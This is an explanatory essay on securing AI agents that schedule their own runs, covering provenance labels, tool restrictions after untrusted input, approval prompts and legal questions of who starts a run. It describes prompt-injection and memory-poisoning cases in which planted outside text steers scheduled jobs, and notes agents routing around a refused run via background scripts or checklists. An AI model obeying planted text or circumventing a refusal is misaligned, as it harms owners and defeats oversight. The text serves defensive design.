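The most general defence is provenance, a record of where an instruction came from and who had the authority to give it. The harness labels each piece of text with its source when the text arrives. When the model writes something new, the harness gives it the labels of everything in the model's context:

sources(new text) = sources(text 1) ∪ sources(text 2) ∪ …

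A summary of the stranger's comment therefore keeps the stranger's label, however thoroughly the model rewords it. Before the agent creates a job or sends a message, the harness compares the sources behind that action, S, with the owner's list of trusted sources, T:

allow the action if S ⊆ T, or if the owner has approved this exact action

If the agent read the comment before it wrote the morning prompt, S includes the stranger and the harness refuses to create the job.

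Maloyan and Namiot built this check around a model of OpenClaw's scheduling path. Each approval works only once, so changing the address a job reports to requires a new one. In a replay of the typical result from their trials, the check blocked the outsider's job. It allowed a job that came only from the owner's text. They have not deployed the system or measured how much ordinary work it blocks, but they plan to measure that on 50 harmless tasks.

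The harness has to enforce the labels, because showing them to the model has little effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) found that telling the agent where content came from helped only slightly, reviewing its operations helped more, and doing both helped most. Using the labels to give untrusted memories less weight in ranking is also too weak. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), it did no better than having no defence.

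Text also has to keep the label of its original source each time a tool or agent passes it on. In simulated attacks in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), false text reached the agent's memory through a tool that the agent trusted. The attack succeeded every time when the text took on the tool's label, and never when it kept the label of its original source. However, the defence also made the system reject a true correction from a low-trust source and give a wrong answer, where a system without the defence answered correctly.

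A digital signature can't replace this kind of label, because when an agent rewrites a stranger's text and saves the result, the agent's signature on it is genuine. In *MemLineage*, Ouyang and Hou (2026) found that signatures alone stopped only one of three kinds of memory attack. Their full system, which also records which older entries influenced each new one, stopped all three and added less than a millisecond to each operation. However, the attacks were scripted and didn't adapt to the defence.

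MemLineage estimates how strongly each old entry influenced a new one and ignores influence below a threshold. Ouyang and Hou found that a threshold of 0.30 looked safe when the agent had rewritten the text once, but after five rewrites the threshold had to be 0.10 or lower. Scheduled runs that summarize one another's notes could reach five rewrites in a day.

Trust labels can apply to a whole session or to each item separately. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes whole-session labels as sound but impractical for interactive agents, because one outside email makes everything from that session untrusted. Labelling each item is more usable, but an attacker can write text that blurs which source a statement came from. Whole-session labels seem better for schedules, since an agent creates far fewer triggers than notes.

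### Closing the scheduling tool after outside text

The harness can label the whole session with a single flag, which it sets once the agent reads anything from outside. After that, the session can no longer create or edit triggers. This doesn't depend on the model's judgement or on tracing individual sentences.

OpenClaw recommends a fixed version of the rule, in which any agent that handles untrusted content has no access by default to the cron tool or to the tools that start other sessions and send them messages. Without the second restriction, the agent could pass the untrusted text to a session that can still schedule runs. OpenClaw also lets only the owner use the cron tool, whatever the configuration. That wouldn't have helped in Maloyan and Namiot's trials, because the owner made the request and the outsider supplied only a detail of it.

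This restriction is a serious drawback for a coding agent, which reads other people's comments all day and would lose its scheduling tool almost immediately. One remedy is for the agent to create its triggers first, while the context contains only the programmer's request.

Another safeguard, which OpenClaw suggests, is to have a separate reader agent without tools summarize untrusted content for the main agent. A planted instruction can survive in the summary, so the summary should still be labeled as outside content. If the reader can return only "passed", "failed" or "waiting", it can't pass on an instruction, and the harness can accept the result without setting the flag.

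### Keeping schedules out of the agent's files

The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit every file in their workspace. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) notes that such agents keep their memory and configuration in plain files with no integrity check. Li and colleagues add that agents' notes have no version history and no control over what enters them. If the schedule is also a plain file, any tool that can write to it can schedule work without going through the scheduling tool's checks.

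The harness should keep triggers where only the scheduling tool can change them. Blocking the file-editing tools isn't enough, because an agent with a terminal could still change the files. Hermes keeps its jobs in an ordinary file, and its developer, Nous Research, acknowledges that the guards on file writes don't cover the terminal, which runs under the same user account. The harness also needs to isolate the terminal from the scheduler's files, which takes more work to set up.

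Memory files usually have to stay editable, so Tan and colleagues' defence, DASGuard, checks each edit on a copy before saving it. It looks for instruction-like text in the parts that changed, traces where that text came from, and removes whatever lacks a trusted source. They report strong results, but their benchmark has only 23 clean or borderline cases for measuring false alarms. Even if DASGuard raised no false alarms on those, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 12%.

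None of this would have protected Ash if the harness had checked only the memory file, because the harmful text was in a document the file linked to. The harness should save a copy of any linked document with the trigger, and treat a changed version as new outside text.

### Checking the prompt when it is saved and when it fires

Hermes scans each stored prompt when someone creates or updates a job. According to Nous Research, Hermes blocks prompts with hidden characters or obvious attempts to steal credentials, and it also scans any context that someone adds for a single run. As a side effect, the scan blocks one common way of sending a secret key to a web service, even GitHub's own, so users have to put such requests in a script or use another tool.

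This kind of scan finds text that looks like an attack. *Utility Under Attack* tested plainly worded false statements that contained no instructions, and they never triggered the screening. The statements made up 1.2% of the stored text and removed two-thirds of the memory's value. For an agent that schedules its own runs, the equivalent would be a wrong address or a false claim that a reviewer has approved the change. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover attacks on memory.

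The second check is necessary because the text a run receives can change after the agent creates the job. In Hermes, for example, a job can automatically include the latest output of another job. If the other job reads the web, new outside text enters the prompt at each run. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that current defences typically check stored entries only when the agent writes them.

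When a scheduled run is due, the harness can compare the stored prompt with a fingerprint taken when the prompt was created, and refuse the run if they don't match. It can then check the sources again, in case the owner has stopped trusting one of them, and label everything it adds to the prompt. These checks need no model call. If a planted instruction still gets through, limits on the run's actions matter more than the scan. By default, Nous Research blocks dangerous commands in scheduled runs if they would otherwise need a person's approval.

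### Tracing a trigger back to a message

The harness already needs a record of which run created each trigger and which human message led to it, so that it can stop all the jobs that came from a request. That record should also list any outside sources that were in the context when the trigger was created, and any later edits to the trigger. The agent should not be able to change the record.

Such a log makes it possible to clean up after an attack, though it doesn't prevent one. If the programmer learns that the stranger's comment was malicious, she can search for its label and find the morning job, any notes that came from the comment, and the runs that used them. She can easily delete the job, but removing the comment's influence from later summaries is harder, and *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* found no method that guarantees it. A version history would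 at least let her restore the notes from before the agent read the comment.

OpenClaw creates a task record for every cron run but never for a heartbeat, so someone who checks only the task list won't see what a heartbeat read or changed. A log also accumulates private messages unless it stores message identifiers instead of the full text.

### Reminding a user about an email

These rules would block some ordinary requests. Suppose the programmer opens an email from a conference organizer and types "remind me on Friday about what this email says". The reminder has to contain an outsider's words, so the harness would refuse it or ask for approval. If that happens with every reminder, she will soon approve requests without reading them, or turn the protection off.

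The harness can instead allow a reminder that only notifies the user. On Friday, ordinary software shows her the saved text without calling a model or any tools. If the email contained a planted instruction, she would see an odd sentence, but no agent would act on it. The harness can therefore let a session create such reminders even after it has read outside text.

Hermes has something close to a notify-only tool, since its script-only jobs send a script's output to the user without calling a model. But the agent can write the script, and a script can do much more than display text. A safer tool would accept only the text and a time, and always send the text to the owner.

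A notify-only reminder can still mislead a person, for instance with a link to a fake login page, so it should name the email's sender and show the email's text as a quotation. The text can also get back to an agent if the person replies to the reminder. When someone replies to a scheduled message in Hermes, the agent normally sees the old message marked as a past delivery, so that it doesn't treat tasks in the message as new requests. The marker disappears if the user turns off the standard header and footer. The harness should keep a reminder's text labeled as coming from outside wherever the text goes next.

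The programmer's morning run needs a model, so a notification can't replace it. But the harness could write the prompt itself from a fixed template, and let the agent fill in only the time, the pull request number and the commit. That gives the harness three kinds of trigger to handle:

| Trigger | What happens when it fires | After the session has read outside text |
|---|---|---|
| Notify-only reminder | Software shows the saved text to the owner | Allowed |
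| Run from a fixed template | A model follows a prompt that the harness wrote | Allowed once the harness has checked the values |
| Run from a prompt the agent wrote | A model follows the agent's wording | Needs the owner's approval |

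## Deciding which schedules need a person's approval

An agent-written prompt needs the owner's approval if the session has read a stranger's text, but most triggers don't carry that risk. The builder still has to decide which of the others the programmer should approve before they run. She could approve every trigger the agent creates, only those whose runs could do damage, or none, with limits and logs used instead.

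### Ask always, sometimes or never

One argument for requiring a person's approval for every trigger an agent creates is that a ten-second answer may apply to a thousand runs. The person also hasn't seen the prompt those runs will follow, because the agent wrote it. And if every trigger needs approval, none can skip it because someone put it in the wrong category.

Nous Research applies this rule when an agent in Hermes subscribes to events from an outside service, which creates a standing trigger. According to Nous Research's *Security*, Hermes asks the user about such a subscription even in "YOLO mode", which turns off most other safety prompts. The company doesn't apply the rule to cron jobs, since an agent can create one directly from a request in chat. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which advises the public on computer security, comes closest to recommending that agents ask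 every time. In August, ASD (2026) told individuals to keep a person reviewing, approving and monitoring what their agents do.

When a programmer tells an agent to "watch this change until the tests pass," she has already asked for a trigger. If the harness then asks her to approve that trigger, the only sensible answer is yes, and she learns to approve without reading.

Most official guidance would have the harness ask for a person's approval when an action could have serious consequences. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by ASD and partner agencies, calls for approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets or the deletion of critical records, according to a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. CyberScoop reports that the agencies want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency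 likewise tells government teams to maintain approvals for agents' use of high-impact tools.

In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a list for AI agents (OWASP, 2025). The list introduced a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarizes as granting only the autonomy an agent needs for safe, bounded tasks. For scheduling, that would mean asking for a person's approval when a trigger gives the agent more freedom than the request required.

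Something still has to judge a schedule's consequences. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model sort tools into categories such as deleting or spending, using only their names, descriptions and input formats. A simulated rule blocking one category missed 14% of the tools that belonged to it. A harness can avoid this weakness by classifying a trigger by the tools its runs will have. If those tools can only read test results and message the owner, the trigger counts as read-only, regardless of its prompt.

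The last option is never to ask for approval. Anthropic does this for session tasks in Claude Code, where Claude creates the job and then confirms its timing and identifier to the user. The user relies instead on a 50-task limit, a seven-day expiry and the ability to list and cancel jobs. Brady's Springdrift goes further. Its agent can create and change its own recurring work within hourly limits, and the user sees a notice whenever a job starts, finishes or fails.

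If agents can schedule runs without approval, subject to a quota and a log, they can arrange a follow-up at midnight without waiting for anyone, and people don't have to review requests they would nearly always approve. But a quota limits the number of runs and has little effect on what each run does. A single run can delete a database while staying well within a quota of 20 runs an hour, and the log will only record the deletion. Anthropic's position is safer than it looks because creating a job doesn't approve the actions its runs take, which still go through Claude Code's permission checks.

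### How carefully people approve

The value of an approval prompt depends on whether people read it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier figure, cited by the newsletter Resilient Cyber, was 93%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

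Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for coding sessions and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier that Claude Code uses in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted.

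The company published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers worked in a supplied environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers may be more careful with their own files. Still, fatigue explains only the drop in the catch rate from 17% to 5%. Even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands, so a builder shouldn't expect a single well-timed question to catch most bad triggers.

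Human reviewers did better in Yan's main experiment, in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through 18 scripted actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People whose approval was needed for every action blocked 59.6% of these. They read a plain-language description of each action, which may be one reason they did so much better than Anthropic's testers, though the tasks and the people were also very different.

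Another group first set a standing rule (allow, ask or never) for each of four categories: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Their rules were mostly cautious, with "ask" chosen for 114 of 140, but they approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that had to approve every action. Those approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 overreach actions that ran. The reason for the difference is unclear because Yan compared whole designs and added some people to the standing-rule group after random assignment had ended. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that fewer prompts will make people read each one more closely.

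People who get too many questions also turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. Similarly, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 80 of 290 user reports to users who had let every action through automatically, and 31 to prompts that told the user too little. For instance, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

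Learning a user's preferences from these approvals would be a mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or delivery pressure instead of growing trust. Hermes has a command that searches a user's past approvals and suggests which to make permanent. Nous Research limits the risk by excluding destructive commands, however often the user approved them, and by applying only the suggestions the user selects.

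Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though it doesn't show that they spot dangerous ones, since some users probably just prefer another approach. A proposed schedule is more like a plan than a single command, so the difference supports asking people to approve triggers.

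### When to ask

A job scheduled every 15 minutes runs 96 times a day. The people in Yan's study who approved everything spent an average of 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. At that speed, approving every run would take almost 13 minutes a day, and many of the prompts would arrive at night. Anthropic's testers were refusing one dangerous command in 20 by their fiftieth prompt, which this job would reach in about half a day, though the testers saw all their prompts in one sitting. Any run that waits for approval would also miss its scheduled time.

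Asking a person to approve every run makes sense only when the runs are rare and each one needs a fresh decision. A monthly payment to a contractor, for example, means 12 requests a year, each with a new amount to check.

When the agent creates a schedule, the programmer is often still at the keyboard and remembers what she asked for, so she can compare her request with the agent's prompt. One careful approval can then cover a lot of work. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that runs measurements on laboratory instruments. A person approves a series of measurements once, including its objective, method, candidate samples, injection volume and budget. The agent can then submit samples, read results and repeat failed measurements, but it cannot approve a series itself, choose samples outside the approved set or exceed the budget. The person can also revoke the agent's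 permission to act, and the revocation takes effect before the agent's next action that changes anything.

A person who approves a schedule when it is created can't know what the agent will find later. A harness can instead request approval before the agent's first action with outside effects, meaning one that changes something other people or services rely on, such as pushing code, sending an email or spending money. The programmer's check could then run 84 times overnight and interrupt her only if the agent was about to push a fix. She would also see the actual fix before approving it, instead of giving general permission in advance.

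The user may be asleep when an approval request arrives. In a Hermes chat, the request expires after 300 seconds by default if nobody answers. The command doesn't run, but the user can ask for it again later. In scheduled jobs, Hermes refuses dangerous commands immediately. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for running agents inside other software, takes the same approach to unattended work. The operator decides in advance which capabilities a run has, and if the run is refused something, it ends with a visible failure.

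For work that can wait, the agent can instead save the proposed fix as a draft and end the run, and the harness can send the draft to the programmer. If she approves it in the morning, the harness checks that the branch hasn't changed and then pushes exactly that draft. This way, the run doesn't stay open overnight, and she knows which change she is approving.

A user's approval should not extend to later actions by accident. Hermes offers the options "once", "session" and "always". If the user approves a command pattern with "always" during a chat, scheduled jobs can also run commands of that kind, which would otherwise be blocked. Someone who clicks "always" to finish a cleanup task may not realize that the approval also covers scheduled jobs. A separate list of approved patterns for unattended runs would prevent this.

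For most triggers, it is best to ask for a person's approval once at creation if the runs can change anything, and again only if a run needs an action that the first approval didn't cover. A trigger that can't change anything usually needs no approval.

### What the approval should show and fix

Suppose the programmer had asked the agent to repair the tests as well as watch them, and the agent proposes a morning run that may push a fix. The approval request should show what the run will do in terms she can check, and the harness should then prevent the run from doing anything else.

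| Item | What she sees | What ends the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The full stored text, with any outsider's words marked | Any edit to the text or to a file it relies on |
| Times | Once, tomorrow at 9:00 in her time zone | An extra run, or a start after 11:00 |
| Tools | Read test results; push to this branch; message her | A new tool, or a new version that can do more |
| Accounts | Her code-hosting account, for this repository | Any other account, or the loss of her own access |
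| Spending | At most 100,000 tokens and no paid services | A higher limit |
| End date | Tomorrow at 11:00 | A later date |
| Results | A private message to her | A new recipient, or her removal as one |

Cron notation is a poor way to show times. For a recurring job, the approval request should list the next few runs as clock times and give the maximum number of runs and their total cost. "Up to 1,008 runs over seven days, costing up to $630" describes the ten-minute check far better than `*/10 * * * *`. Claude Code already prints the next run time beneath the call that creates a job.

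The spending limit should be listed separately. In the discussion below *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, the developer and a commenter agree that the agent treated access to a paid key as permission to spend money. They propose asking once for approval to spend up to a set amount, since people would soon click through a repeated warning.

The harness should make the comparison when the run starts, using a stored copy of every item. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) describes a similar check in a system for managing agents at work. An approval makes an action eligible to run, but the system still checks the current task, scope and ownership first.

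A run can continue under its existing approval if a change gives it fewer tools, a smaller budget or an earlier end date, because it then does less than the programmer agreed to. A run with more tools, a larger budget or a later end date needs a new approval. Any edit to the prompt should also require one, because software can't reliably tell whether the new wording permits more or less than the old. Changes to the list of recipients need care too, since removing the programmer makes the list smaller but hides the results from the person who approved the job.

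An approved job's recipients or prompt can change without anyone editing the job. In Hermes, a job with the delivery target `all` sends its results to every home channel connected at the time of the run. If a user approved the job when only her private chat was connected, it would also post to a team channel she set up later. In Claude Code, the file `loop.md` can supply the default prompt for `/loop`, and an edit to the file takes effect at the next repetition. The approval should therefore store the actual recipients and prompt text, not just a name such as `all` or `loop.md`. A new model can also behave differently with the same prompt, so after a model change I would end the approval for a job that changes things and only notify the user for a read-only one.

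Handling a refusal takes as much design as handling an approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to do a task after a refusal, as their designers intend. If the programmer rejects the morning run, the agent might start a background script that sleeps until nine, or add the task to its heartbeat checklist. The harness should record the refusal with her original request and block both workarounds. Telling the agent not to try again also helps, but it is a weaker safeguard.

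### Creating a job paused

A job also has to wait while the programmer decides whether to approve it. If an agent creates a job and then pauses it, the scheduler might start the job between the two steps. Hermes avoids this with a `--paused` option, which, according to Nous Research, saves the new job as disabled, with no next run time, in a single step. Hermes also stores the time and a reason, which by default is "Created paused; awaiting operator approval." When an operator resumes the job, Hermes schedules the next future run.

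Nous Research says the option blocks only automatic runs. An operator can still use "Run now", which can resume the job as well as run it, so someone who tests the job once this way should check afterwards whether its schedule is on. The company also says pausing is not a security boundary against an operator who can run jobs.

Hermes's paused option does little to restrain the agent. The agent's scheduling tool accepts the option but doesn't require it, and the tool can also resume and run jobs. Nous Research describes no check that would stop an agent in a chat session from resuming a job it had just created. Scheduled runs can't resume jobs by default, because Hermes withholds the tool from them.

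The paused state works as a real approval only if the harness itself sets the paused option on every trigger that needs approval, removes the resume and run actions from the agent's tool for those jobs, and keeps the approval record where the agent can't write. A one-off job also needs a rule for what happens if its scheduled time passes before the person answers. Dropping the job and notifying the person is safer than running it late.

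The waiting period is a good time for a trial, because the programmer will learn more from its result than from rereading the prompt. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* advises running the prompt interactively against test data before activating a scheduled task, then opening the first several scheduled runs to see what they did.

### A default for each kind of trigger

The table gives a starting point for a personal coding agent. The numbers are judgements and would need adjusting after real use. If the session has read outside text, the stricter rules for planted instructions also apply.

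| Trigger | Approval | Expiry | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification to the owner | None; the harness lists it | After it fires, or 90 days if it recurs | 20 waiting at once |
| Read-only check reporting to the owner | None, if it reads only what the request covers | Seven days, or when the condition is met | One per request, within the request's token budget |
| Run that changes things | Once at creation, and again for any action outside the approval | Two hours after the set time for a one-off job; seven days for a recurring one | A fixed number of runs and its own budget |
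| Run that may create further triggers | Once at creation, for the whole chain | One end date that no later trigger can pass | Generation number of at most 2, three live triggers, one shared budget |

A notification runs no model, so at worst it is a nuisance or misleads her, and she can delete it.

For a read-only check, the condition about what it reads is important. Two of the overreach actions in Yan's study only read data (bank transactions and private messages). A run that sends what it reads to someone else also has an outside effect, so a check that reports to a team channel belongs with the runs that change things.

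Approval for a chain of triggers should cover only follow-ups with the same tools or fewer. If a read-only run creates a trigger that could push code, the new trigger should start paused and stay paused until the programmer approves it.

### The ten-minute check and the morning run

The ten-minute check is read-only and reports to the programmer, who asked for it minutes earlier, so under the table's rules it starts without approval. The harness shows one line with the next run time, the expiry date and a way to cancel. If the tests stay stuck, the one-million-token budget ends the check long before the seven-day expiry.

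The check can also create the morning run, so it would strictly fall in the last row. The simplest solution is to settle this in the afternoon, while she is there, by adding a sentence to the harness's confirmation: "The agent may also schedule one later check of this pull request, before noon tomorrow, that can read test results and message you." She can delete the sentence. If she leaves it in, the agent can create the morning run that evening from the harness's fixed template, without waking anyone for approval.

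Without that sentence, the harness would create the morning run paused and ask her to approve it. If she didn't answer by eleven, the harness would drop the run and she would miss the test report, which is acceptable because she could look it up herself. Dropping a run that renews an expiring certificate would not be acceptable, so that run needs approval well before the evening.

Reasonable people would fill in the table differently. A bank's security team might require approval for both triggers, because even a read-only run uses her credentials when nobody is present, and ASD's advice to individuals also supports this. A developer whose agent works in a disposable container might require approval for neither. Nous Research already skips its dangerous-command checks in containers, on the grounds that the container protects the host computer. That reasoning fails once the container holds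 a token for her code host, since the agent can use the token to change things outside the container.

Some people would require approval only when a run affects others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer named Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding but reviews the agent's work himself when it touches other teams. By that standard, the morning run could push a fix to the programmer's own branch without asking but would need her approval to reply to a reviewer. The table is stricter about the push because nobody will be watching at nine and colleagues may already have built on her branch. Kai's rule would be reasonable for someone who works alone on a branch that she can easily restore.

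The hardest case is a run that may create further triggers. Hermes's default ban would block the programmer's morning run, and Springdrift's hourly limits would let the agent keep creating jobs she had never seen. The table lets each check schedule one follow-up, because a stuck queue is a good reason to look again later. Any further extension needs her approval.

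## Deciding whether a run the agent scheduled counts as started by a person

If the harness's confirmation includes a sentence about one later check and the programmer leaves it in, she has approved the morning run before the agent schedules it. But the agent picks the hour, and she won't be there when the run starts at nine. Whether she counts as having started it can affect which web pages it may fetch, which software licence it needs and what an auditor expects to find in the log. The rules on these matters differ on what counts as starting something, and few seem to have been written with self-scheduling agents in mind.

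### Cause, request, foresight and presence

A rule could use any of four tests to decide whether a person started a run.

Under a causal test, a run counts as started by a person if a person is anywhere in the chain of events that led to it. Adding scheduling steps doesn't change the result, so the test works well for deciding who pays. But a person installed each agent, so every run passes, and the test can't support a rule that has to treat some runs differently.

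The request criterion is whether a person asked for the run, which is what most people would mean by "started by a user". The difficulty is deciding how closely the run must match the person's words. The ChatGPT user waiting for a package, for example, never mentioned Gmail or an hourly check. Requiring a request to give the time and method would rule out nearly all plain-language requests, but accepting any run that serves the user's purpose would let an agent schedule almost anything. A workable rule in between counts a trigger as requested if the agent set it while answering the user's message, in order to do what the message asked, and told the user about it. Approving a trigger should also count as asking for it.

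Under a foresight test, a run counts as started by a person if that person could reasonably have expected it. This suits open-ended requests, where the user expects the agent to take steps she hasn't listed, and courts use a similar test for negligence. But a company could make every run foreseeable by warning in its terms that the agent may schedule further work. Users also can't predict agents well. In the ReLiveGym simulations, repeated runs of the same agent on the same task often differed greatly, so watching an agent once is a poor guide to what it will do next time.

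Under a presence test, a run counts as started by a person if someone was there when it started. A harness can check this from its own records, and a person who is there can stop the run. But if a user says "remind me at 3pm to push the release branch" and is at lunch at three, the run fails the test, even though she chose both the task and the time.

To compare the tests for whether a run counts as started by a person, suppose that the programmer's harness allows three generations of runs instead of the two suggested earlier, and that it never asked her about later checks. At nine, the morning run finds the programmer's tests still waiting. It schedules another run for midnight to search the test company's public support forum for other users with the same problem.

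| Run | Generation number | Cause | Request | Foresight | Presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The afternoon run, in which she asks the agent to watch the change | 0 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ten-minute check that evening | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The nine o'clock run, which a check scheduled | 2 | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |
| The midnight forum search, which the nine o'clock run scheduled | 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

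The nine o'clock run is the hardest to classify. Someone who asks an agent to watch slow tests might expect it to check again the next day. The tests still hadn't passed, so a lenient reader could argue that she asked for this run too. But the agent set the run's trigger during a run she hadn't started, and nobody told her about it.

In this chain, runs with higher generation numbers pass fewer tests, but the number can't replace the tests. Suppose she types "thanks" before leaving, and in the run this message starts, the agent schedules a weekly search for slow tests. Those searches are generation 1, like the ten-minute checks, but nobody asked for them. If she had approved one later check that afternoon, the nine o'clock run would pass the request test and still be generation 2. A recurring job also keeps its number, so a check on the seventh day has the same number as the check ten minutes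 after she asked.

### Web pages that ask robots to stay away

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages, but the file itself doesn't block them. OpenAI's ChatGPT-User program fetches pages when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and OpenAI says, "Because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply." PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that on 9 December 2025 OpenAI removed wording that had committed ChatGPT-User to following the file.

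Google's common crawlers always follow robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore it "because the fetch was requested by a user."

Both companies use something like the request test, but neither rule mentions a fetch that an agent scheduled. The midnight search clearly fails the test. Checking a public status page every ten minutes is less clear, because the programmer asked for it once and the software repeats it. OpenAI also states that ChatGPT-User does not crawl "in an automatic fashion", a phrase that fairly describes fetching a page all night while nobody is present.

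An older Google tool, described in *Feedfetcher*, raises the same question. It regularly refreshes news and podcast feeds for people who have subscribed to them. Google has it ignore robots.txt because, it says, the tool behaves as "a direct agent of the human user, not as a robot". By that reasoning, one explicit act by a user covers every later fetch, whether or not anyone is present.

That supports treating the programmer's ten-minute checks as hers, but Feedfetcher does much less than an agent. It fetches only addresses that users have supplied and never looks for further links. It also shouldn't fetch feeds from most sites more than about once an hour, and her check runs six times as often. The precedent doesn't extend to the midnight search, where the agent chooses the site and the links to follow.

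A company can also call a fetch user-initiated without exempting it from robots.txt. Anthropic uses that term for the pages its Claude-User program fetches in response to questions, but it has all its bots follow robots.txt.

Site owners may not accept the exemption either. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* cites data from TollBit, which tracks AI bots, that ChatGPT-User reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed it in the first half of 2026. TollBit counts any such request as a bypass, whatever the operator's reason, so the data doesn't show how many of the fetches came from schedules.

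Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, uses a definition that depends more on whether a person is present. Its *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) describes the "Agent" category as automated activity "acting in real time on a person's behalf". In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker explain that often "there's a human waiting on the other end". Nobody is waiting for the midnight forum search, so it fits the category poorly and might belong under data collection or monitoring, which Cloudflare classifies separately.

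The category matters because, since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default for newly added sites has been to block agents, but not search crawlers, on pages with ads. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. If so, an agent's visit is unwelcome even when its user is waiting, and the case for exempting a scheduled visit is even weaker.

A cautious builder would have every scheduled run follow robots.txt, whether a person or the agent scheduled it. If a site disallows a page, the run can report that and give the programmer the link so she can open it herself.

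### Licences and subscriptions

Microsoft makes a clearer distinction in its licensing rules for robotic process automation, which is software that operates ordinary programs by clicking and typing as a person would. Its guidance for Microsoft 365 (Microsoft, 2025) describes an attended bot as one "triggered by explicit actions of that person" and treats any other bot as unattended. One example is a process that sends Excel reports at midnight, which needs its own licence. Somebody presumably set up that process on purpose, so asking for a run in advance does not make it attended. Every run after generation 0 in the programmer's chain would count as unattended.

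Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) bar access "through automated or non-human means, whether through a bot, script, or otherwise", unless the customer uses an API key or Anthropic explicitly permits it. Anthropic offers scheduling as a feature of Claude Code, so those runs are presumably permitted. In April 2026, cloud tasks drew on subscription usage just as interactive sessions did. Anthropic also capped the number of runs per day, excluding one-off runs.

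For a while, Anthropic planned to count programmatic use separately from interactive use. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code programmatically* announced that from 15 June 2026, subscribers' use of the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and of `claude -p` (a command that runs Claude Code from a script) would draw on a credit "separate from your interactive usage limits". According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions*, the credit would have been $20 a month on the Pro plan and up to $200 on larger plans.

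Anthropic paused the change on the day it was due to take effect. In October, its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) confirmed that both kinds of use still count toward the ordinary limits when the user signs in with a subscription.

The planned dividing line depended on how a request reached Claude, which is easy to measure but matches none of the four tests. If the programmer had typed `claude -p` herself and waited for the answer, her request would have used the separate credit. A `/loop` that she left running overnight in an open terminal would presumably have counted as interactive, although nobody was there.

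Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* states that its advertised limits "assume ordinary, individual usage". That wording could cover a ten-minute check and exclude a thousand of them without anyone having to decide whether a person started each run.

### Contracts, decisions and oversight

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, allows software to make contracts. Its definition of an electronic agent includes a program "used independently to initiate an action" and "without review or action by an individual". Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions".

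If the midnight run bought an hour of priority testing from the test company's automated shop, the purchase could be a valid contract even though the run passes only the cause test. The Act's official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool and generally holds the person who uses it responsible for the results. The Act's drafters also expected that programs might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to the courts to adapt. It is less clear what a court would do if an agent bought something its owner never wanted.

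Whether Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies depends on how a decision is made, regardless of who started the run. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a recruiter clicks a button and an agent rejects forty applicants, the run passes all four tests, but the rejections are still solely automated. If a generation 3 run only ranks the applicants and the recruiter then weighs each one, Article 22 probably doesn't apply.

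Having a person only sign off on the ranking may not be enough to make the decision a human one. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender relied heavily on it. The article has exceptions, including explicit consent, but someone who has consented can still demand "human intervention".

The EU AI Act covers systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and its definition doesn't depend on whether a person starts each run. Article 14 requires that high-risk systems can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". For an agent that runs on a schedule, that period presumably includes overnight runs. Nobody has to watch every run, but the overseer must be able to stop the system, and the oversight must suit the system's risks and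 level of autonomy.

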